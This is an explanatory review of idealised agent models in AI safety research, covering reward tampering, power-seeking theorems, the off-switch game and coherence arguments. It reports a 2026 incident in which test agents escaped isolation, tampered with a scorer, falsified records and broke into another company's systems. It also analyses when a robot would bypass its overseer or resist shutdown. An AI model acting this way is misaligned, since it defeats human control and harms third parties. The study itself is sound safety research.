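The commenter then separated three questions that the scale combines. The first is how strong the arguments are for the analogy between the ideal algorithm and the real code. The second is how much evidence supports the formal statement itself, which can range from a proof to repeated failures to find a counterexample. The third is how well justified the model's assumptions are, and in particular whether they assume away the core of the problem.

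A result about AIXI can be rigorously proved and still rest on a very weak analogy to real systems, and improving the proof doesn't strengthen the analogy. However, AIXI sometimes resembles a real system more closely than other models do in the respect that matters. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning often assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. AIXI Labs argues that such theories fail to address the central problem of safety, which is how an agent should generalise when some mistakes are catastrophic. The algorithms in these theories are much more realistic about computation than AIXI is, but AIXI's environments can contain traps from which an agent can't recover. A researcher studying irreversible mistakes may therefore have good reason to choose AIXI, even though it is less realistic overall.

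Wyeth thought it unrealistic to expect better than the third or fourth level. The commenter was more optimistic and suggested ways to use unproven methods inside a system with proven properties. For example, a neural network that we don't understand can suggest two factors of a large number, and a simple program can multiply them and reject any wrong suggestion. We don't need a theory of the network to trust an answer that passes. A more ambitious version would prove that, whatever the network suggests, the whole system can never do worse than some fixed harmless policy, such as doing nothing. This is much harder when there is no easy way to check a suggestion, which is often the case in safety.

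### Precision and known error

Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020) started an exchange about how precise a theory of rationality has to be before anyone can build on it. "HRAD" stands for "highly reliable agent designs", a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the foundations of agency. Rice built on Rohin Shah's argument about levels, described earlier, and defined a precise theory as one that still works two or more levels above the subject it describes.

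David Manheim objected that moving up a level always loses predictive power, even when the theory is exact. He argued that a precise theory is valuable because it lets us calculate how much we lose. Economists know that people aren't perfectly rational, and psychologists describe their behaviour better. But Manheim said economists are still better off with the rational model because they can at least begin to estimate how wrong it is, whereas they can't tell how the errors in a psychological model will affect the economy as a whole.

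This is a better account of precision than Rice's. The formula for a stone falling in a vacuum works for short falls because we can calculate the effect of the air, and we know not to use it for long ones. By the same standard, AIXI is a very imprecise theory of anything other than AIXI itself, even though its mathematics is exact.

The participants also disagreed about what a precise theory would have to do. According to *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, it might let people build one agent they understand from the ground up, or predict the behaviour of any agent they are given. The second goal is far more demanding. The researcher John Wentworth said he was mainly working towards it and expected it to be achievable. Kosoy thought it too ambitious without restrictions on the agent's design, because no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave. Richard Ngo, then still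 sceptical, was enthusiastic about imprecise theories of intelligence but expected them to come more from cognitive science than from mathematics.

Shah worried mainly about how indirectly such work connected to real AI systems. He was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans because they concerned the system that people would eventually build. He also accepted that some informal ideas about AI apply directly enough to be useful. His example was correcting the mistaken belief that people could always just unplug a dangerous system. Such an argument can be fairly imprecise and still be reliable, because it takes only one step to apply it to a real system.

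Rice and Manheim (2022) developed the exchange into a paper that collects four central arguments about HRAD. A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation*, evidently Manheim because he had helped Rice write the paper, said that only two of its routes to safety involved building agents. He also said Wyeth was wrong to think MIRI had planned to build agents based on Bayesian decision theory. In his account, its researchers were first trying to find out what they didn't understand, and building a safe system was only a possible eventual outcome.

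### Why it is easier to show that a plan fails

Wyeth's greater confidence in negative conclusions is logical. You can show that a plan is unsafe by finding one thing that would go wrong, but to show that it is safe you have to consider everything that might.

He also worries that abstract models are particularly unsuited to superintelligent agents. A model always leaves something out, and an agent that optimises hard enough may find and exploit the omission. Suppose a plan for controlling an AI system relies on a program that scores the system's proposals. The program works well, except that it gives an extremely high score to one harmful proposal in every 10,000. If the AI considers ten proposals, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one of these. If it considers 100,000, it is almost certain to find one, and it will choose it because nothing harmless scores as highly. A model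 that treats the scoring program as perfect would therefore be nearly right when the AI considers few proposals, but disastrously wrong when it considers many.

One commenter replied that optimisation can also repair a model. An AI that knew its goals were an imperfect copy of what people wanted could look for the errors and correct them. The commenter thought that if such an AI's goals started close enough to the right ones, it would move towards them, though nobody knows how close they would need to be. Wyeth didn't think this immediately solved the problem. To rely on it, designers would have to know that their first system started close enough, which is itself a positive conclusion about a very capable agent.

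Part of the asymmetry comes from the stakes. If a model wrongly implies that a plan will fail, we may waste time or give up a good plan, whereas if it wrongly implies that a dangerous plan is safe, we may use it. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for positive conclusions, but it doesn't make negative ones more likely to be true.

Some positive conclusions pass safely from an ideal model to a real system. In an encryption method called the one-time pad, the sender tosses a coin for each bit of a message and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. The receiver has a record of the tosses. Every possible encrypted message is equally likely whatever the original was, so an eavesdropper without the record learns nothing about the original's content, even with unlimited computation. Real eavesdroppers have limited computation, so the method is secure against them too.

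A proof that AIXI would behave safely under some plan would not transfer in this way, because it would cover only AIXI, whereas the theorem about the one-time pad covers every possible eavesdropper. If AIXI avoids a disaster because it correctly predicts the consequences, a weaker agent might cause that disaster by mistake. Wyeth prefers models that have "taken the limit" of increasing intelligence because a positive conclusion has to hold through large increases in intelligence. He acknowledges, however, that these models leave out how an agent's intelligence begins to grow.

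### When negative conclusions fail

Using a model to find flaws in a plan also fails if the flaw depends on a false assumption in the model. Suppose a plan relies on encrypting dangerous files with an ordinary 128-bit key. AIXI could read the files because it can consider every key instantly. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Unless the encryption has some other weakness, the plan's failure against AIXI is no reason to expect it to fail against a physical machine.

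AIXI's limitations can mislead in the same way as its powers. A plan might rely on two AI systems cooperating because each can reason about what the other will do. That plan might fail for two copies of AIXI, since each considers only computable hypotheses and the other copy is not computable. Agents with a shared reflective oracle don't have this problem, so the failure may come from using AIXI as the model rather than from the plan.

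A model can also mislead by idealising one part of a situation and leaving the rest crude. The commenter who questioned AIXI Labs' claim about convergence gave an example from work on assistance games, in which a machine tries to find out what a person wants and help them get it. The commenter complained that one argument that such machines would fail was based on a machine that learns as well as is theoretically possible and a person who can send only the simplest signals. This resembles the problem of the second best. If people would also have better ways to communicate with better learners, a model that improves only the learner may predict failures that would never happen.

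The same commenter suggested the useful check of applying the argument to a case where we already know the answer. If a machine can't learn what people want because it knows that its observations pass through its own hardware, then it seems that humans can't either. But we know that our observations pass through our eyes and nerves, and we still learn what other people want. Either the argument is wrong or it depends on some difference between people and machines that needs to be stated.

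### Exploratory engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) earlier defended using ideal agents to study safety in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*. They observed that engineers mostly made AI systems safe by testing them or proving things about their code, and that both methods require an existing system. They wanted to predict the hazards of classes of future agents from the agents' mathematical structure.

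Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that physical law allows but nobody can yet build. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let someone write the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also cite Alan Turing, who worked out what computers could and couldn't do several years before anyone built one.

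They accepted that AIXI itself doesn't qualify, because it is uncomputable. They therefore relied on finite variants, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information, and said that the results they described didn't depend on infinite computation. These results mostly concern agents that seize control of their own rewards, the first worked case below. Using a computable variant is a good way to avoid the mistake in the encryption example, but a computable agent may still need far more computation than any physical machine could provide.

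The comparison with physics makes the AI research look somewhat stronger than it is. Feynman relied on laws that every device has to obey, whereas the AI results hold for agents with a particular structure, such as those that maximise expected reward, and future systems need not have that structure. Feynman also needed to show only that tiny writing was possible. A safety researcher who finds that some possible agents are dangerous still has to show that people are likely to build agents like them. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that their models might never lead to useful designs, and that they stretch Drexler's definition. They compare their models with those that the computer scientist Butler Lampson used in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem" (how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on), which computer security researchers then studied.

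A conclusion about an ideal agent can depend on a single assumption. AIXI never needs to act at random, because some definite action is always at least as good. But Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring showed that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, even the simplest random agent can sometimes do better than the most intelligent deterministic one. Suppose the way out of a maze is to turn left at the first junction and right at the second, but the junctions look identical and the environment wipes the agent's memory between them. A deterministic agent never gets out, because it makes the same turn at both junctions. An agent that tosses a coin at each junction gets out a quarter of the time.

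Tests on real systems could reveal which assumptions matter, and AIXI Labs plans to test hypotheses from its theory on agents built from language models. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* describes a common obstacle, in which a model that researchers can test with the available experiments may not apply to many other kinds of system, and a very general model may be hard to test. AIXI is extremely general, and the superintelligent systems that Wyeth most wants to understand aren't available for experiments. A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggested using the theory more modestly, by treating AIXI as a baseline and measuring when and how far trained agents depart from it.

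## Reward tampering, power seeking and the off switch

Researchers have used idealised models of agents to argue that very capable AI systems would seize control of their own rewards and seek power whatever their goals, but also that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. The first two conclusions are warnings, and the third is close to a guarantee. All three depend on explicit assumptions, so we can change the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold.

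### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations before it receives them. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains, the agent can use the box to give itself the highest reward, 1, at every step, whereas without the box it can expect an average of less than 1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes, such as AIXI, will therefore use the box. Ring and Orseau's arguments are written in a formal style but are not complete proofs.

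An agent can have reason to look for the box without knowing that it exists. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step for working. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it could find a way to set its own reward to 1 per step, and finding out would take ten steps without reward. If the robot has 100 steps left, its expected reward is 60 if it works throughout and about 56 if it searches first. With 1,000 steps left, the figures are 600 and about 614. So an agent that plans far enough ahead will look for the box even if it probably isn't there.

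Whether an agent uses the box depends on what it maximises. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is to predict its observations would also use the box, because the box can supply very predictable ones. But an agent whose goal is to gain new knowledge would not use it consistently.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models reward tampering as $r = d(\check{r})$, where $\check{r}$ is the reward a person means to give, $r$ is the reward the agent observes, and $d$ represents any change the agent has made to the channel between them. If the agent makes its sensor always read 1, then $r$ is 1 whatever $\check{r}$ is.

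Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent could tamper with its reward even if it tries to learn what the reward stands for. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever a room is tidy. The robot might conclude that its goal is a tidy room or a pressed button, since both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. If it presses the button itself, it receives a reward, just as the second hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data, and they say that no observation could refute the hypothesis that the goal was the reward itself.

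The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports researchers' conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. If a little more energy always made its rewards a little more secure, an agent that cared only about reward would have no reason to leave any for growing food. The argument also requires the agent to have a wide range of possible actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that simple systems with restricted actions lack this range, though a system with internet access may have it.

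Several changes to the agent would block the argument. One is to make it myopic, so that it cares only about rewards in the near future. Cohen and colleagues discuss this option with reservations. In the example above, a robot that looked only 100 steps ahead would keep cleaning.

Another remedy, proposed by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, is for the agent to evaluate its plans using its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward function so that any room scored 1. An ordinary reward maximiser would do so. A robot using the proposed method would not, because it would stop tidying after the rewrite, and its current function rewards tidy rooms. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function, but the robot might still cover its camera if it judged tidiness by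 what the camera showed. It might also try to stop its owner from correcting the function, because the correction would lead to worse results by its current standards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study more generally when an agent has an incentive to tamper in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI aims directly at reward, whereas training a neural network uses reward to adjust the network's weights, making it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The network might come to represent reward and aim at it, but it could also learn habits that earned reward during training, or a goal that happened to correlate with it.

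*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a clear case of an agent pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests, even though only opening chests had earned it rewards. AIXI would not have made this mistake once it had worked out what the reward depended on.

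Thorstad also mentions an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which worked much like a delusion box. But the agent may have tried the bucket during training, received a reward and done it again. We could distinguish this from the ideal agent's reasoning by looking at how the agent behaves in a situation that never came up in training. An ideal reward maximiser would tamper as soon as it worked out that tampering would increase its reward, even if it had never tried it.

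*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts a change of this kind as systems improve. A simple agent only connects its action with the reward, like a bear that does a trick to get a fish. A more intelligent agent would understand that its reward is a number in a computer's memory that it could change.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to communicate despite OpenAI's attempt to keep them isolated, and hundreds of them helped break into another company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined their messages and reasoning with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. These agents looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the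 automated scorer, and the break-in seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

This looks like the behaviour Ring and Orseau predicted, in the situation that most favours it. If honest work can earn nothing, even a small chance of fooling the scorer is worth taking. The agents also planned around a detailed picture of the scorer. They already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to disguise their methods. A system only repeating an old trick would be unlikely to plan this way.

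Other details don't fit an agent that maximises its own reward. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances of passing, to gather information for the others. AIXI would do this only if it expected to gain from it later. The agents were also keen to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, which a scorer with the full record would also have seen. METR isn't sure why, but mentions as one possibility that the agents had learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, they were acting on a habit from training rather than working out what this scorer would reward.

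The agents attacked the scoring process, but we don't know whether they did so for the ideal agent's reason. They may have wanted to pass their tests or help their "peers", or they may have learned during training that fooling scorers works. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

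*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the mere possibility of future tampering would give an agent strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people until it could take control. This follows if the agent cares about all its future reward, but not if it only wants to pass the test it is taking, because then it has nothing to protect once the test is over. The July incident is good evidence that capable systems will sometimes attack their scorers, but much weaker evidence that they would try to secure their rewards forever.

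### Why most goals favour open options

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

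Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows an optimal policy.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final outcome, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose among three. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent takes the right door with probability 3/4.

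Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular distribution of goals, so they counted the ways a goal's values could be rearranged among the outcomes. For example, if a goal gives the four outcomes values of 9, 4, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those values. The 9 is behind the left door in six of them and behind the right door in the other 18, so three quarters of the rearrangements favour the right door. They say that "most" reward functions favour the option with more possibilities, meaning that for any starting goal, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one option over the other favour that one.

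They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$, and the average is over the reward functions it might have. The discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the agent cares more about the distant future. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has power 1/2. An agent that can stay in either of two states, or move between them, has power 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average.

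Researchers usually model being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid that state under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game immediately, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations and remain in them indefinitely. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

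Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They didn't prove it, and said they didn't yet understand formally when or why agents that seek power take it from others. They described one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They pointed out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so real goals aren't drawn at random.

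The result depends surprisingly little on the assumption that the agent is optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider a range of decision procedures, from optimal to random. What matters is that the procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing its goal would change the outcome. In the example of the doors, an agent that looked for the worst outcome would also take the right door for three quarters of the rearrangements. An agent that picked one of the four outcomes at random would take that door three quarters of the time. This makes the result more robust, but it also means that the tendency to seek power has little to do with intelligence.

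Turner later criticised the original paper. He wrote that a colleague had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring this advice had made his work less useful. He also said the paper had wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. We can't tell from the training process alone whether a system is like this.

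### How far the critics agree

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random goals but reaches a more modest conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and asks what we could predict about her choices if we knew nothing about her desires. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

This is consistent with the example of the doors, where the right door has an advantage only when Sia can choose among its three outcomes later. If chance decided which of the three she got, she would compare the left outcome with their average, and each door would have an even chance of being better. Gallow agrees that random desires make an agent more likely to choose acts that give her more choices afterwards.

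He finds that Sia would also be biased towards preserving her desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is more likely to have a very high or very low value than an act with many possible results, whose values average out. It is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several acts. In one of his examples with three acts, her chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

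The bias towards certainty doesn't clearly favour power. If Sia is unusually disruptive, staying alive could leave more to chance than shutting down. Improving her own mind might also leave more to chance, because she couldn't tell what she would choose afterwards. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

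Gallow emphasises that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to acquire a fortune first. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would have to give up little to gain power. Gallow answers that what counts as giving up little depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about her desires.

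Thorstad asks how much power an agent would seek. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe would require an agent that wants power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't show that an agent would go that far.

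He also attacks the method of counting goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among three. Staying on is best under three quarters of the rearrangements. Now suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent can enter "Dreamland", a set of nine harmless states in which it counts sheep and from which it can never return. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so going there is best under three quarters of the rearrangements. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all nine states as the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in both examples.

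This is a strong objection to counting, but it leaves a simpler argument for the same conclusion. A robot that wants to deliver coffee can't do so from Dreamland or when it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. To use this argument, we have to know that the robot's goal concerns the outside world and outweighs whatever else it cares about. Thorstad similarly says that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how it will behave, because the agent acts on the values it has. For that, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce.

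Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can identify an action as wrong and still do it. METR found that agents in the July incident recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, and joined in anyway.

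The agents in that incident acquired access and privileges that nobody had given them, as a means to a narrow goal. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. There is less evidence of long-term power seeking. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a second-hand summary of an earlier METR study, reports that no company had found clear evidence of it in the systems it had in use.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

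Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) looked for a way to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

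Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad and never makes a mistake, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot should wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, whatever the robot believes about the action. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot learns that its plan was bad. Their reasoning matches a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility.

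The robot has to see the switch this way. If it thought lightning would switch it off 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − $e$) − 0.4 × 10 × $e$ = 6 − 10$e$. At an error rate of 10 per cent this is 5, and the robot should still wait. At 40 per cent it is 2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to bypass the human.

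The number 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. The two figures match whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is probably good. The robot will then wait only if the human's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it will wait only for a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time, and if it is certain, only for a human who never errs.

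That may be the right policy if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure when it should be only 60 per cent sure, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot will act at once and achieve an average of 2, when waiting would have achieved 5. The off switch therefore fails when the robot is wrong and doesn't know it, which is when people most need the switch to work.

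People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a human of this kind. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how fast the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on the value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot waits when $\Delta$ is positive.

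A designer could make $\Delta$ larger by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. But a robot that knows too little about what people want can't choose good actions to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error. It describes the bell curve and the original model of human mistakes as typically unrealistic.

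Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another assumption in their game, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) concerns a version of the game in which the players don't see everything. An example shows why this matters even when the human never reasons badly. Suppose a program has an update to install. It can detect whether there is a backup, but only the human can see whether somebody is using the computer. All four combinations are equally likely.

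| | Nobody is using the computer | Somebody is using it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a backup | +10 | +5 |
| There is no backup | +10 | −10 |

The program can ask for permission but can't explain what it has seen. If it always asks, the human will agree when nobody is using the computer and refuse when somebody is, because the update is then worth −2.5 on average. The average result is 5. If the program asks only when there is no backup and otherwise goes ahead, the average rises to 6.25. A program that wants only what is best for the human therefore has a reason to bypass her half the time. If it could tell her about the backup, it could always ask and achieve the same 6.25.

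Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' largest assumption is that the robot wants whatever the human wants and treats her decisions as evidence about what that is. A company that trains a network with rewards can't simply assume this, because the network might learn to want a button pressed or to collect many keys. A robot with either of those goals would have no reason to learn from the human's veto, and the theorem would not apply to it.

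### What survives a false assumption

The two warnings weaken gradually as their assumptions become less accurate, while the guarantee can fail abruptly. An agent that chooses carelessly among the outcomes behind the two doors still usually takes the right door. In the off-switch game, the robot's best choice changes from waiting to acting as the human's error rate rises from 39 to 41 per cent. The robot also acts on its own estimate of that rate, so it may bypass a reliable person whom it wrongly believes to be unreliable. This illustrates Wyeth's point that a model has to meet a higher standard when someone uses it to conclude that a plan is safe.

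The argument about reward tampering has held up best, because trained systems have actually tampered with their scoring. But Ring and Orseau's model may predict this behaviour for the wrong reason, so its success here doesn't justify trusting its other predictions. Only the weaker part of the argument about power seeking has held up. Critics accept that agents with random desires would tend to keep their options open, but not that they would seek enough power to endanger people.

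Even without the guarantee, the off-switch game is useful to designers because it shows that they should give a machine no more confidence in its own judgement than the evidence supports, and make sure the person at the switch has the information she needs to judge better than the machine.

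## Whether trained AI systems behave like expected utility maximisers

The agents in all three of these cases choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Many people who expect real AI systems to do the same rely on a coherence argument. They argue that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly give up things it values, and that very capable systems won't do that.

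The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader gives it C in return for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out. An agent that ranked the three items by utility would never get caught this way, because A can't have a higher utility than itself.

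### What the theorems require

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles match those of an expected utility maximiser if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water.
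- Independence: an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, some gamble between tea and water is better than coffee and some other one is worse.

The money pump shows how an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money. But the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem proves an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem only identify axioms that correspond to maximising expected utility. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy avoids being beaten by another policy if and only if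 it maximises expected utility under some suitable set of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on completeness.

### An egg and a wedding album

Suppose a woman can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still can't decide, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that such preferences are very common in ordinary life, and that decision theorists should revise their theory to advise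 people who have them instead of calling those people irrational.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg and a dollar. He offers her the album for both, and later offers her the egg alone for the album. In neither case does she prefer what she has to what he offers, so she might accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer.

But her preferences don't require her to accept twice. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she keeps the album. He argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices.

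John Wentworth once agreed that agents with incomplete preferences needn't lose anything. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that this was a mistake, because such an agent could commit itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones. For example, the agent can be modelled as a committee of two in which either member can veto a trade. One trade would give the first member 3 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. Neither member gains anything if each vetoes the trade that hurts them, but each gains 2 if they agree in advance to make both trades.

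Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto rule, which judges each trade separately. A committee that compared whole plans would accept both trades without having to rank everything. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports him with several theorems, but a commenter on it objected that the proposal still completes the agent's preferences and just does so all at the first step.

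The commenter has a point. If the committee can also choose between plans by lottery, then any plan that can't be improved for one member without hurting the other maximises some weighted sum of the two members' utilities. An observer who watches the committee carry out one plan could therefore describe it as an expected utility maximiser. But the committee's next plan might maximise a sum with different weights, so the description might not help to predict what the committee does. The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

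A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called its title plainly wrong and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Coherence theorems do exist, and avoiding certain blunders requires some kinds of consistency. But Thornley is right that an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences. We need experiments to find out whether training produces complete preferences.

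### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Any policy maximises some utility function if we can choose the function after seeing the behaviour. Even the victim of the money pump is a maximiser if its utility depends on how often it goes round the cycle. So a system whose behaviour fits some utility function need not pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

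*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence excludes no behaviour.

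This kind of pressure is plausible where inconsistency is expensive. A company whose purchasing system kept buying back its own stock at a loss would soon fix the system. But nobody has a reason to remove a language model's circular preferences among three paintings it will never buy.

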